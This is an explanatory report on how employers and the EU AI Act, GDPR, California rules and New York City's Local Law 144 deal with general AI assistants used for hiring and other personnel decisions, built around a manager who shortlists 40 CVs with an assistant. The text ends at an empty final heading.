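# Keeping general AI assistants out of personnel decisions: intended-purpose regulation and workplace practice

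## The problem: one assistant, any use

Companies sell general AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, for open-ended use, and the assistants respond to almost anything a user types. Employers license them for office work such as letters, meeting notes and spreadsheets. The same products will also compare job applicants, rate an employee's performance over the year or suggest whom to dismiss, and lawmakers in several jurisdictions have attached special duties to AI that does this kind of work. An employer may well want an assistant for office work but not for personnel decisions. Whether it can separate the two is first a practical matter for the firm. It also matters for the laws, because many of them start from the use a maker intends for its product, and the maker of a general assistant has no particular use in mind.

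### Why the same product drafts and ranks

A dedicated recruitment tool is software built and sold for hiring. It typically has a place to enter the vacancy, a record for each applicant and a screen that shows a score or shortlist. The seller knows before the first sale what customers will use it for, and can test whether the scores disadvantage groups such as older applicants or people with foreign degrees. A firm that does not want AI to rank its applicants can decline to buy the tool or leave the ranking feature off.

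A general assistant has no separate ranking feature to omit or switch off. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, and that its developer has trained further to follow instructions. The user types a request, perhaps attaching documents, and the model produces an answer a word or part of a word at a time, based on everything in the conversation so far. If the user asks for a letter to a supplier, the model writes a letter. If a manager pastes in the appraisals of twelve workers and asks which four to make redundant, the model writes a ranked list with reasons. It produces both by the same procedure from different user text, without any programmer having written a redundancy function.

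This also explains why a developer cannot simply remove a model's ability to rank workers. To rank twelve workers, a model has to read several documents, compare them against some criterion and put them in order. The firm's purchasing staff need the model to do the same when they compare twelve bids for a cleaning contract, so removing the ability would spoil that use too.

In practice, recruitment tools and general assistants overlap. A software company can build a recruitment tool on the same language model that powers a general assistant, and an HR team can get a general assistant to do much of what the recruitment tool does by giving it standing instructions and a folder of job descriptions.

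### Duties that follow a stated purpose

Use-based regulation bases duties on what people use an AI system for, or what its maker intends it for, rather than on what it can do. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is the best-known example. Its drafters took the idea from product safety law, where it is easier to see how it works.

Since 1985 the EU has regulated goods such as lifts, toys and medical devices through a common scheme, now called the New Legislative Framework. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes how it works. Legislators set essential requirements, and the manufacturer assesses its own product against them before sale, on the theory that nobody knows the design and production process better. The manufacturer then puts the CE mark on the product, which can move freely across the EU. For medicines, by contrast,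 a public authority makes its own assessment before anyone may sell the drug.

Calling a product "accurate" or "safe" means little until someone has decided what it is for, and a scheme of this sort leaves that decision to the manufacturer. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the EU's law on medical devices, defines a device's intended purpose as the use the manufacturer indicates in its label, instructions, sales materials and clinical evaluation. The duties that apply depend on that purpose.

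A product's legal status can depend on what its maker says it is for, though the maker's statement is not always enough. The law firm Covington (2012) reported a ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union on ActiveTwo, a machine that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. Its Dutch maker, BioSemi, had not designed it for diagnosis or treatment, and researchers used it to study cognition. The court held that a product falls outside medical device law if its manufacturer does not intend it for a medical purpose. On that reasoning, two machines with the same electronics could have different legal status because their makers had described them differently.

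In July 2026 the same court added a second condition in a case about blank wristbands for hospital patients, which the law firm Osborne Clarke describes in *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026). In its brochure, the manufacturer mentioned medication errors and giving the right drug to the right patient. The court held that the wristbands were still not medical devices, because a device needs both a medical purpose in the maker's description of its use and an objective capacity to serve such a purpose, and a blank strip of plastic only identifies people. Osborne Clarke infers that the maker of a real medical device cannot escape the law by deleting the medical language, either. The ruling is about medical devices and does not settle anything under the AI Act. Still, a capacity test works for wristbands because they can do so little, and it would hardly distinguish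 one general assistant from another, since any capable one can rank applicants. The distinction would then depend mostly on the maker's description.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, extended the purpose test to AI in its April 2021 proposal. An AI system's classification would depend on its intended purpose, "in line with existing product safety legislation", and not only on the function it performs. The legal scholar Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the finished Act as product safety legislation "at heart".

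In 2021, the law firm Taylor Wessing noted an objection to the draft that the same product could be ordinary AI in one case and high-risk AI in another, with heavy penalties for whoever classified it wrongly. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, discussing the draft's ban on manipulative systems, argued that sellers could try to get around a rule about intention by offering general-purpose systems for the customer to configure, and that few sellers would admit to a forbidden intention anyway. These criticisms came before most people had used a general assistant. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a year and a half after the proposal, and as Smuha recounts, its rapid spread pushed legislators to add duties for the developers of general-purpose models, which the first draft had lacked. They kept the purpose test for high-risk uses.

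### The terms

The European Commission's online copy of the Act's *Article 3* defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name or trademark. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority for anything other than private, non-professional purposes. Here, the deployer is usually the employer.

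The intended purpose is the use the provider intends, as shown in its instructions for use, sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. The wording closely follows the medical device definition. It does not refer to how the customer or the customer's staff intend to use the system.

The Act's main duties apply to its high-risk category, which includes listed uses in hiring and managing workers. The rules for these uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. In the draft that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius analysed, most of the duties fell on the provider, but the provider of a general assistant may know less than any other party about how it is being used.

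In this report, a "personnel decision" is a decision about an identifiable applicant or worker, such as hiring, pay, promotion, appraisal, discipline or dismissal. The term does not come from the Act. Writing a job advertisement is not a personnel decision, because the advertisement concerns nobody in particular. Typing up a dismissal letter after a manager has decided without AI is not one either, though it comes close. If the manager asks the assistant to "strengthen the reasons", that comes closer still.

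### Forty CVs

Suppose a firm licenses a general assistant for drafting and forbids staff to use it for personnel decisions. A manager with 40 applications for a vacancy pastes in the CVs and the job description and asks for the best five. The assistant returns five names, each with a one-sentence justification. She invites those five to interview and uses the assistant to draft the rejection she sends to the other 35.

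The provider sold the assistant for general use. The firm bought it for drafting and ruled out using it for recruitment. The manager, who had a deadline, turned it into a recruitment tool by typing one sentence, and 35 applicants lost their chance at the job without anybody at the firm reading their CVs.

The manager might instead ask only for a short summary of each CV, with no scores or ranking, then read all 40 summaries and pick five applicants herself. She may believe she has kept to the rules, since she made the decision and the assistant only condensed some documents, which is close to what the firm bought it for. But she based her choice on the summaries. If one of them left out the reason for a two-year gap, or changed "led the project" to "worked on the project", that applicant's chances changed and the manager had no way to notice. An AI output's real effect on the substance of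 a decision, even when a human formally decides, is called material influence. The size of that effect here is an empirical question. It could be small, and it could differ a good deal between a careful reader and a hurried one.

### Three means of exclusion

The firm in the example relied on a written policy, the employer's own rules on what staff may use AI for. Management issues it, usually with HR and the lawyers. Rather than a ban, the law firm Proskauer recommends that employers limit AI in people management to approved and clearly defined uses, vet those uses with counsel and train staff in them. Either approach works only if the manager with the 40 CVs knows the rule, sees that it covers her case and follows it unsupervised.

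Technical enforcement covers settings, filters, access limits and monitoring that block or detect a use. The employer's IT or security administrators operate these controls, although the provider or a separate security company generally builds them. An administrator might stop staff from uploading files that carry an HR label, or set an alert for text that looks like a batch of CVs. A block acts before the assistant answers, but an alert may reach someone only after the manager has sent her invitations. The controls cover only the systems the employer runs, so they miss the manager who opens a private account on her own phone. This is an example of unsanctioned use, in which staff use AI tools, accounts or functions their employer has not approved.

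With model-level refusal, the assistant itself declines the request. The provider can train it to do this. Alternatively, the provider or the employer, depending on the product, can write standing instructions that accompany every conversation ("do not assess job applicants"). The model has only the conversation and those instructions as information. Forty CVs from a real vacancy look the same as forty CVs from a training exercise for recruiters, and a request to summarise them looks like any other request to summarise.

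An employer can use all three together. Human review is a different safeguard, in which a person with authority to change the outcome examines an AI recommendation before it takes effect. It assumes the assistant has already played a part in the decision, so it matters most where the firm has failed to keep the assistant out or never tried.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Nobody has a complete record of cases like the manager's, from her request through the assistant's answer to the letter that the 35 applicants received. Each piece of evidence covers a different part of that sequence.

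| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Legal texts | Who owes which duty when the manager pastes in the CVs | Whether anyone complies |
| Provider contracts | What the firm promised the provider about such uses | Whether the provider ever checks |
| Surveys | How many managers report doing this, on private accounts too | Whether they remember and answer truthfully |
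| Usage logs | What people actually typed into one product | What they did with the answer, or typed elsewhere |
| Product documentation | Which blocks and alerts an administrator can turn on | How many firms do so, and how much gets through |
| Tests of models | Whether a certain model refused a certain request | Other wordings and later versions |
| Experiments on human review | How far AI advice shifts people's choices | Whether managers with real vacancies behave the same way |
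| Enforcement records and lawsuits | That a use occurred, or that someone alleged it, and how the authorities responded | How many cases never came to light |

Legal argument can show that a rule has a gap, or that a proposed fix would create a new one, but finding out how often the gap affects anyone requires other evidence.

The summary variant causes problems in several rows. A manager who asked for the best five applicants will answer yes to a survey question about "using AI to make decisions", but one who asked for summaries may answer no in good faith. Her request is also hard to pick out in a usage log that contains thousands of other requests to summarise documents. A test in which a model refuses to rank applicants doesn't show whether it would have summarised their applications.

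The evidence an employer needs also depends on what it means by preventing a use. If it means that no manager will ever do it, a single documented case shows failure, so evidence from tests and court files matters a great deal. If it means that few managers will do it and that the firm will usually find out, one case proves little, and the employer needs to know how often staff try, how often a control stops them, and how often anybody notices. These rates are much harder to get, because the people best placed to supply them are managers who broke a rule and employers who would have to admit it.

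## What the EU AI Act says about purpose

The manager who asked her firm's assistant for the best five of 40 applicants used it for a purpose that the EU's AI Act lists as high-risk. That alone does not make the assistant a high-risk system. The classification depends on what the provider intended, and it determines the firm's duties. Depending on how the provider described its product, the firm may have the fairly short list of duties that apply to users of regulated systems, the much longer list that applies to manufacturers, or, on one plausible reading, neither.

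### Purpose and misuse

Under Article 3(12), the provider's own materials determine an AI system's intended purpose, including "the specific context and conditions of use". Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that does not accord with the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. An obvious example is a manager with a deadline pasting CVs into an assistant bought for drafting.

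Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse along with those of intended use. This duty applies only to systems that are already high-risk. If the assistant is not, its provider has no duty under Article 9, even if it can foresee the manager's behaviour.

Article 6(2) makes a system high-risk if it falls under one of the uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including border control and employment. Most entries refer to AI systems "intended to be used" for some task. In the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May, this phrase means the intended purpose that the provider has defined. The provider has to classify the system before putting it on the market, so a recruitment tool is high-risk even if nobody has used it yet. An assistant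 that thousands of managers use for shortlisting may not be high-risk, because the classification depends on the purpose its provider defined.

The law firm DLA Piper reads the Act differently and says that the user defines the purpose of a general-purpose tool. This describes office life well enough, but it does not fit Article 3(12), which defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends. It would also leave Article 3(13) with almost no misuse to cover, because every misuse would create a new intended purpose to match it. Under Article 25, a user can change a system's purpose, but then takes on the duties of a provider, so DLA Piper's reading holds only for users who take on those duties.

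### The employment uses on the list

Point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. Point 4(b) covers systems intended for making decisions about workers' terms of employment, promotion or termination, allocating tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits, or monitoring and evaluating their performance and behaviour.

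The European Commission reads both points broadly. A system evaluates a candidate if its output "appreciably influences" the hiring decision, for instance by putting some applicants ahead of others. A decision about a worker is covered even when a human formally makes it, if that person relies significantly on the system's output. Termination includes redundancy, so a request to pick four of twelve workers for redundancy clearly falls under point 4(b). Assigning desks or moving a lunch break within a shift is not covered, because it does not alter anyone's terms of employment. The Commission also describes the monitoring and evaluation of workers as systematic, which leaves some room to argue that a manager's single request for comments on one employee's year is not covered.

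The list of high-risk uses also covers some drafting. Although writing a job advertisement is not a personnel decision, it can affect who applies and who qualifies. The Commission would exempt a system that turns a recruiter's chosen tasks and qualifications into a job description. If the system works out the necessary qualifications itself from a general description of the post, it should count as high-risk. A manager who gives the assistant only a job title leaves it to choose the qualifications, so a firm that licenses the product "for drafting only" may already be allowing one of the listed uses.

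Adding a human review at the end does not change a system's classification. In the Commission's view, classification depends only on whether the intended purpose includes a listed use, and a person's involvement cannot change that purpose. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with a high-risk system. A provider that tells customers to have a recruiter check every ranking has met part of that duty, but its system is still high-risk.

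### The exemptions and the CV summary

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk category, even though its purpose is on the list, if the system is intended for one of four kinds of task:

- a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents;
- improving the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
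- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

The reasoning behind all four is that such a system does not materially influence the decision. The European Commission wants the exemptions read narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

A system that profiles people cannot be exempt. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Profiling always involves some prediction, assessment or judgement, as ranking applicants on merit clearly does, so classifying people by age or height is not necessarily profiling.

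The Commission illustrates the boundary with invented systems. Several come close to what a manager might type into a general assistant.

| Request to the assistant | Nearest system in the draft guidelines | Commission's view |
|---|---|---|
| Name the best five of 40 applicants | Matching tool that scores CVs and returns a "top 5", which recruiters may override | High-risk |
| Score applicants' written answers | Tool that scores answers and ranks applicants for interview | High-risk |
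| Put the details from the CVs into a searchable table | Tool that organises CV information in an internal database | Exempt |
| Tidy up the wording of a finished promotion report | Writing assistant that edits reports after managers have decided and given ratings | Exempt |
| Compile this month's attendance records | Tool that turns timekeeping data into reports, without scores or flags | Exempt |
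| Summarise each CV | None | Open |

The promotion report example applies only if the managers have already made their recommendations, written the reasons and assigned the ratings, and the system creates no new content. Asking an assistant to "strengthen the reasons" in a dismissal letter would probably not meet these conditions, because stronger reasons are new content.

The "top 5" example matches the manager's request almost word for word. No example matches her other option, a short summary of each CV without scores, but several passages are relevant to it. The Commission would exempt a system that sorts degrees into standard categories, and accepts that software displaying "unaltered employment history" may fall outside the list. A summary alters that history by leaving things out. In an example about visa files, the exemption applies only if the system does not filter out or hide documents,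 or label any of them as more or less useful. More generally, the Commission counts analysis as filtering if it influences who reaches the next stage.

By that test, summaries that the manager relies on to choose five people look more like filtering than formatting. If she adds the single word "relevant" to a request for each applicant's experience, the assistant also has to compare the CV with the job, which the Commission expressly counts as a high-risk function. Extracting only employers, dates and degrees is less likely to count as high-risk.

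The manager cannot claim an exemption for her request, however carefully she words it, because exemptions apply to whole systems. The provider claims one before sale by documenting its own assessment and registering the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, simplified this duty but kept it. A provider could hardly register a general assistant as a system intended for narrow procedural tasks. A provider also cannot split a shortlisting tool into an extractor, a summariser and a sorter and exempt each part, because the Commission assesses linked components together if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. It applies the same principle to AI agents that carry out chains of actions.

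### A product sold for everything

Most of these examples assume a system with a specific task. A general assistant's provider may mention no particular use in its materials, leaving it unclear whether hiring is an intended use. The European Commission addresses this in paragraph 12 of the draft. If the provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". This applies in particular where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's capabilities, as ranking CVs is with current assistants.

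A disclaimer alone does not rule out a use that the provider's other materials promote. The limits should be clear, concrete and coherent across all the materials. For example, if a provider's terms of service forbid using the product to select job applicants, but its website offers HR teams a sample prompt for comparing candidates, the prompt would override the terms under the Commission's approach.

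The Court of Justice may not accept all of this. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court can interpret the Act authoritatively. Article 3(12) refers to the use "as specified in the information supplied by the provider", and a provider could argue that a brochure promising help with any task specifies nothing. It could also cite a footnote in the same draft on software for assessing tenders. There the Commission accepts that such a system is not high-risk just because it is "theoretically capable" of evaluating an offer from a self-employed bidder, but this concession ends if the use in effect selects or evaluates the bidder instead of the offer. Paragraph 12 also relies on foreseeability, although the Act uses that idea in Article 3(13) to describe misuse, which by definition lies outside the intended purpose.

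On a natural reading, a company that sells a product for all office work is also selling it for HR work. The opposite reading would reward vagueness, because a company could escape the high-risk duties that apply to a recruitment tool by selling the same ability as part of "anything you need". The Commission's position looks strong where a provider's marketing mentions HR at all, but it is weaker where the provider doesn't mention HR anywhere.

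If the Court accepts paragraph 12, the effect will reach well beyond hiring. An assistant without exclusions would also be high-risk for exam marking and credit scoring, and its provider would have to show that it meets the Act's requirements for those uses. Excluding them is much cheaper, so the draft may lead providers to write careful lists of excluded uses more than it brings general assistants into the high-risk category.

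The provider makes the first assessment and a public authority supervises it. Where one company makes both the assistant and the underlying model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the European Parliament and Council gave this supervision exclusively to the Commission's AI Office. National authorities appear to remain responsible for Microsoft 365 Copilot, to the extent that it runs on other companies' models, and for employers, unless they belong to the same corporate group as the provider. A national inspector who finds managers shortlisting candidates with ChatGPT can therefore act against their employer, but has to send the question about OpenAI to the AI Office as a reasoned request. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers.

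### If the provider has not excluded hiring

If nothing in the provider's materials rules out recruitment, then on the European Commission's reading, the assistant that the manager used for her 40 CVs was high-risk before the firm bought it. The provider should have assessed its conformity with the Act, drawn up technical documentation, written instructions that cover recruitment and affixed the CE mark. The firm is an ordinary deployer. Its own rule against recruitment use does not change the classification, which depends on the provider's intended purpose.

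Article 26 lists what a deployer of a high-risk system must do. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with this year's amendments marked, includes the article in full. The deployer must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the instructions. It must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system operates. It must ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose if it controls those data, and keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months if it controls them. Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. A deployer must also inform people if an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about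 them.

The firm in the example did none of this for the vacancy. It had forbidden the use, so it had not assigned anyone to oversee it, and no one told the 40 applicants about an AI system. If the manager's use counts as the firm's, the firm has breached its duties as a deployer. Under Article 99, the fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For large firms, the higher figure is the maximum.

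This outcome creates two practical problems. First, a provider that disputes the classification will not have written any instructions for recruitment, so the firm has none to follow. Second, the classification applies to the whole system, so on a literal reading the firm is deploying a high-risk system even on days when staff use it only for letters to suppliers. Part of Article 26 would have no application on those days, since there are no applicants to inform, but the duties on logs and oversight would still apply.

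### If the provider has excluded hiring

If the provider has clearly excluded recruitment in all its materials, the assistant is not high-risk when the firm buys it. Under Article 25(1)(c), however, a deployer counts as the provider of a system if it modifies the system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The rule expressly covers general-purpose systems. The European Commission's online copy of the provision, *Article 25*, refers such a deployer to the provider's obligations in Article 16.

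Like a manufacturer, the firm would need a risk management system, a quality management system, technical documentation, a conformity assessment, a CE mark and an entry in the EU database. For employment systems, the firm would carry out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. But it would need to document how another company's model had been designed, trained and tested, which few employers could find out alone.

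Article 25(2) of the Act, as the European Parliament and Council rewrote it in 2026, requires a system's original provider to cooperate closely with the new one. This includes supplying sufficient technical documentation, explaining known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving targeted access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers are not to change its system into a high-risk one. A provider whose exclusions satisfy paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines will probably have met that condition too. The employer would then be the legal provider of a hiring system, and the company that built it would have no duty under Article 25(2) to give the employer any information about it.

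Article 25(4) may still entitle the employer to some help from the supplier. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party supplying an AI system or model for it to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The exception for excluded uses is in paragraph 2 and does not mention paragraph 4. It is unsettled whether a company that has forbidden recruitment use can still owe such an agreement to a customer who used its system for recruitment anyway, and it would be an odd result.

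### Whether one prompt changes the purpose

Article 25(1)(c) can apply even if no one alters the software. It is hard to say which act modifies the intended purpose, because that purpose is by definition the one stated in the provider's documents.

The clearest case is a firm that sets up a shortlisting assistant, with standing instructions and a folder of job descriptions, and tells its recruiters to use it. The firm has issued its own instructions for a listed use, much as a provider would. A firm that tells managers in a written procedure to rank applicants with the ordinary assistant is doing nearly the same thing.

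The manager with the 40 CVs used the system once, for something that both the provider and her employer had ruled out. Her use is hard to call a modification of the intended purpose, because the purpose is what a system is for in general, and she wasn't telling anyone else how to use it. If every departure from the purpose modified it, nothing would count as foreseeable misuse. DLA Piper's reading faces the same objection. A provider's duties also fit her case badly, because a provider has to complete the conformity assessment before the system goes into service, and she had her shortlist within a minute or so of thinking of it.

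A serious objection is that, if only written repurposing counts, an employer can let its managers use the assistant to shortlist candidates for years and avoid becoming a provider by putting nothing in writing. The European Commission reads "decision" and "selection" according to substance rather than form, and a court could do the same with "modify". It would then ask what the firm's staff regularly do with the assistant and whether management knows. This argument is persuasive when the firm tolerates the practice, but much less so for a single breach of a rule that the firm enforces.

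Under the current text, a single forbidden prompt is most likely misuse, so the assistant stays outside the high-risk category and the firm does not become a provider. The firm also has no deployer's duties under Article 26, which applies only to high-risk systems. This part of the Act does not protect the 35 rejected applicants, although data protection law may still cover the decision about them.

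### Whose use it is

All of this assumes that the manager's act counts as the firm's. Article 3(4) defines the deployer by its use of a system "under its authority", which can mean authority over the system or over the particular use. The firm licensed the assistant, gave the manager her account and made her responsible for filling the vacancy, but it had also forbidden what she did.

The better view is probably that the firm remains the deployer. Otherwise an employer could avoid its duties under Article 26 just by writing a ban into the staff handbook. The article's first duty, to take technical and organisational measures so that use follows the instructions, also makes sense only if staff might depart from them. A ban that the firm monitors and enforces may count as such a measure. It would support a defence that the firm met its duties, not that it had none.

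A private account on the manager's own phone is a harder case. The firm has no contract for that system and no control over its settings, and it may not know the account exists. The definition of deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity, but recruiting for an employer is professional. Since the definition covers individuals as well as organisations, read literally it could make the manager herself the deployer. She might even become a provider under Article 25(1)(c), though legislators are unlikely to have intended a line manager to draw up technical documentation. An authority would more likely look at whether the firm knew of such accounts, or should have known, and what it did about them.

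### A ban that covers any use

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers use as well as sale, so the provider's intention is no defence for an employer who uses such a system. If a system falls under both the ban and the high-risk rules, the ban prevails, and according to the European Commission, no safeguard by the provider or deployer can make the system lawful.

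The Act's workplace ban on emotion recognition will seldom apply to a typed exchange about CVs. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, and the Commission has limited the ban in the same way. But some general assistants accept audio and video. If a manager uploads a recording of an appraisal meeting and asks whether the employee sounded resentful, the assistant has to infer an emotion from a voice. The firm could not defend this use by arguing that the provider never intended the product for it.

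Another rule in the 2026 amendments covers more than a system's intended purpose. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans systems intended to generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It also bans systems for which such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. The European Parliament and Council give examples of such measures, including training models to refuse, filtering outputs, restricting uses and detecting abuse. A deployer breaks the rule by using any system to generate such material.

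The legislators had a way to regulate the foreseeable uses of general-purpose systems, but they did not extend it to employment. A provider that consistently excludes hiring as a use in its materials meets the test in the Commission's draft, even if it neither builds a filter nor trains the system to refuse.

### Dates and missing guidance

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The classification rules and the duties of providers and deployers, including Articles 25 and 26, were due to take effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, dated 8 July 2026, moved this to 2 December 2027. The Commission had wanted to tie the date to the availability of standards and guidance, but the legislators preferred a fixed date, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

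Late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities were main reasons for the delay. Providers that follow an official European standard can presume that they comply with the matching requirement. The standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline, they had published one of the high-risk standards, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

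A high-risk system that reaches the market before the duties start has to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The European Parliament and Council explain that the relevant date is when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market. This rule suits physical machines, but providers of general assistants replace the underlying model every few months. A new model looks like a significant design change, but the question is unsettled.

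The Commission's classification guidelines were still a draft in May 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The same is true of its separate guidelines on Article 25, which the Commission says will explain more fully when a deployer becomes a provider. CERRE reported in June that the AI Office was still developing both sets. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to issue guidance on Article 26 but sets no date. Until these texts are published, an employer has to decide for itself whether a manager who uses an assistant to make a forbidden shortlist has only misused it or has made the employer a provider.

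Article 4 already requires deployers to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, however their assistant is classified. These measures must consider the context of use and the people on whom the deployers will use the system. The 2026 amendments softened this duty, so a firm need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy. Training managers on what they may not ask the assistant would be an obvious way to comply.

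## Laws that attach to the decision

If the assistant's provider has excluded recruitment, the AI Act probably does not help the 35 applicants whom the manager turned down. Other laws may help them, because they apply when a firm uses automated output in a decision about a person, and most of them apply regardless of what the provider intended. These laws differ mainly in how large a part the output must play in the decision. EU data protection law has a special rule only for decisions that a machine in effect makes alone, whereas Illinois requires employers to give notice of almost any use of AI in hiring.

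### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts any "decision based solely on automated processing". The law firm TLT explains in *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* that the article applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Losing a chance at a job is such an effect, and the regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. Any dispute about the manager's shortlist would therefore be about whether her decisions were based "solely" on automated processing, since she sent the invitations and rejections herself.

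The Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a similar problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the figure to lenders. The Court held that producing the figure was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender takes the final step. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, from the barristers' chambers Cloisters, quotes the finding that a low score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". The Court reasoned that if only the bank's final step counted as a decision, lenders and agencies could together avoid Article 22.

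The manager followed her list at least as closely as the bank followed its scores. However, the Court was closing a legal gap that arises when two companies are involved, and here one firm both ran the assistant and rejected the applicants. The phrase "in almost all cases" also describes a settled practice, whereas she filled only one vacancy. The stronger argument against her firm is that nobody there assessed any of the 35 rejected applicants, so it is hard to identify a human part in their rejection. Article 22 probably applies. The argument would be much weaker if she had opened the other CVs and been willing to replace a name on the list.

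The SCHUFA ruling extended Article 22 to companies that produce a score for someone else to use, as the law firm Bristows points out in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024). This probably does not make the provider of a general assistant responsible. SCHUFA scored people as its own business, while the provider of a workplace assistant usually processes documents on the customer's behalf, without knowing that the customer is hiring.

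Bristows also notes that the Court treated the article as a prohibition in principle, so applicants do not have to object first. The firm needs one of three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the result. A firm that has forbidden the use will not have prepared to meet these requirements.

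If the manager asks only for summaries and makes the choice herself, Article 22 probably does not apply. The summaries influence her choice, but they contain no verdict for her to adopt. The GDPR's general duties, such as telling applicants how the firm uses their data, apply either way.

### Replacing human judgement

The trigger in California's privacy regulations is almost as narrow. The regulations cover technology that processes personal information to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking" (quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker, 2025). A business substantially replaces human decisionmaking when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. The California Privacy Protection Agency removed the references to artificial intelligence from its draft, explaining that the rules apply to any technology that replaces human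 decisionmaking in this way.

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) sets out a three-part test that a person must pass to count as involved. They must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision on that basis. The manager had the authority, and it is debatable whether she understood how far to trust the list. But she clearly fails the second part because she did not read the CVs, which were relevant information, so her shortlist falls within the rules.

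The summary variant is less clear, but the rules probably don't cover it. The assistant only condensed documents and left the choice to her, so it is hard to say it replaced her judgement. On a strict reading, though, she fails the test again, because she did not read the CVs there either.

They apply from 1 January 2027 and only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million. A covered business must give notice at or before the point when it collects the personal information, and must explain on request how the technology produced its output. It must also offer either an opt-out or a human appeal, although Zweifel-Keegan describes an exception for tools that only assess an applicant's ability to do the job, without unlawful discrimination. Giving notice on time is difficult when the use is improvised, because the 40 applicants had sent in their CVs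 before the manager thought of asking the assistant.

### Substantial assistance in New York City

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers tools that issue "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation" and that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to JD Supra's *Summarizing the Updated Final Rules* (2023). The law applies to hiring and promotion, so it does not cover a request to pick four of twelve workers for redundancy.

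New York City's rules define substantial assistance more narrowly than the phrase suggests. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Proposed Rule Amendments* defines it as relying solely on the output or giving it more weight than any other criterion. The final version kept this approach and also covers output that overrules a conclusion reached on other grounds. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, had objected in its comments on the first draft that the definition was narrower than the statute (CDT, 2022). The objection seems right, because in ordinary English a score that counts for a third of a decision can substantially assist it.

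The manager's request still meets the narrow version because the five names are a recommendation and she considered nothing else. Forty summaries don't obviously count as simplified output, unless each ends with a line such as "strong match".

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. An auditor can make this comparison for a recruitment tool with a fixed scoring method. But the manager made up her criterion as she typed it, so there were no earlier selections to audit, and the firm's only practical way to comply was to stop her from asking the assistant.

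### Any use in a hiring decision

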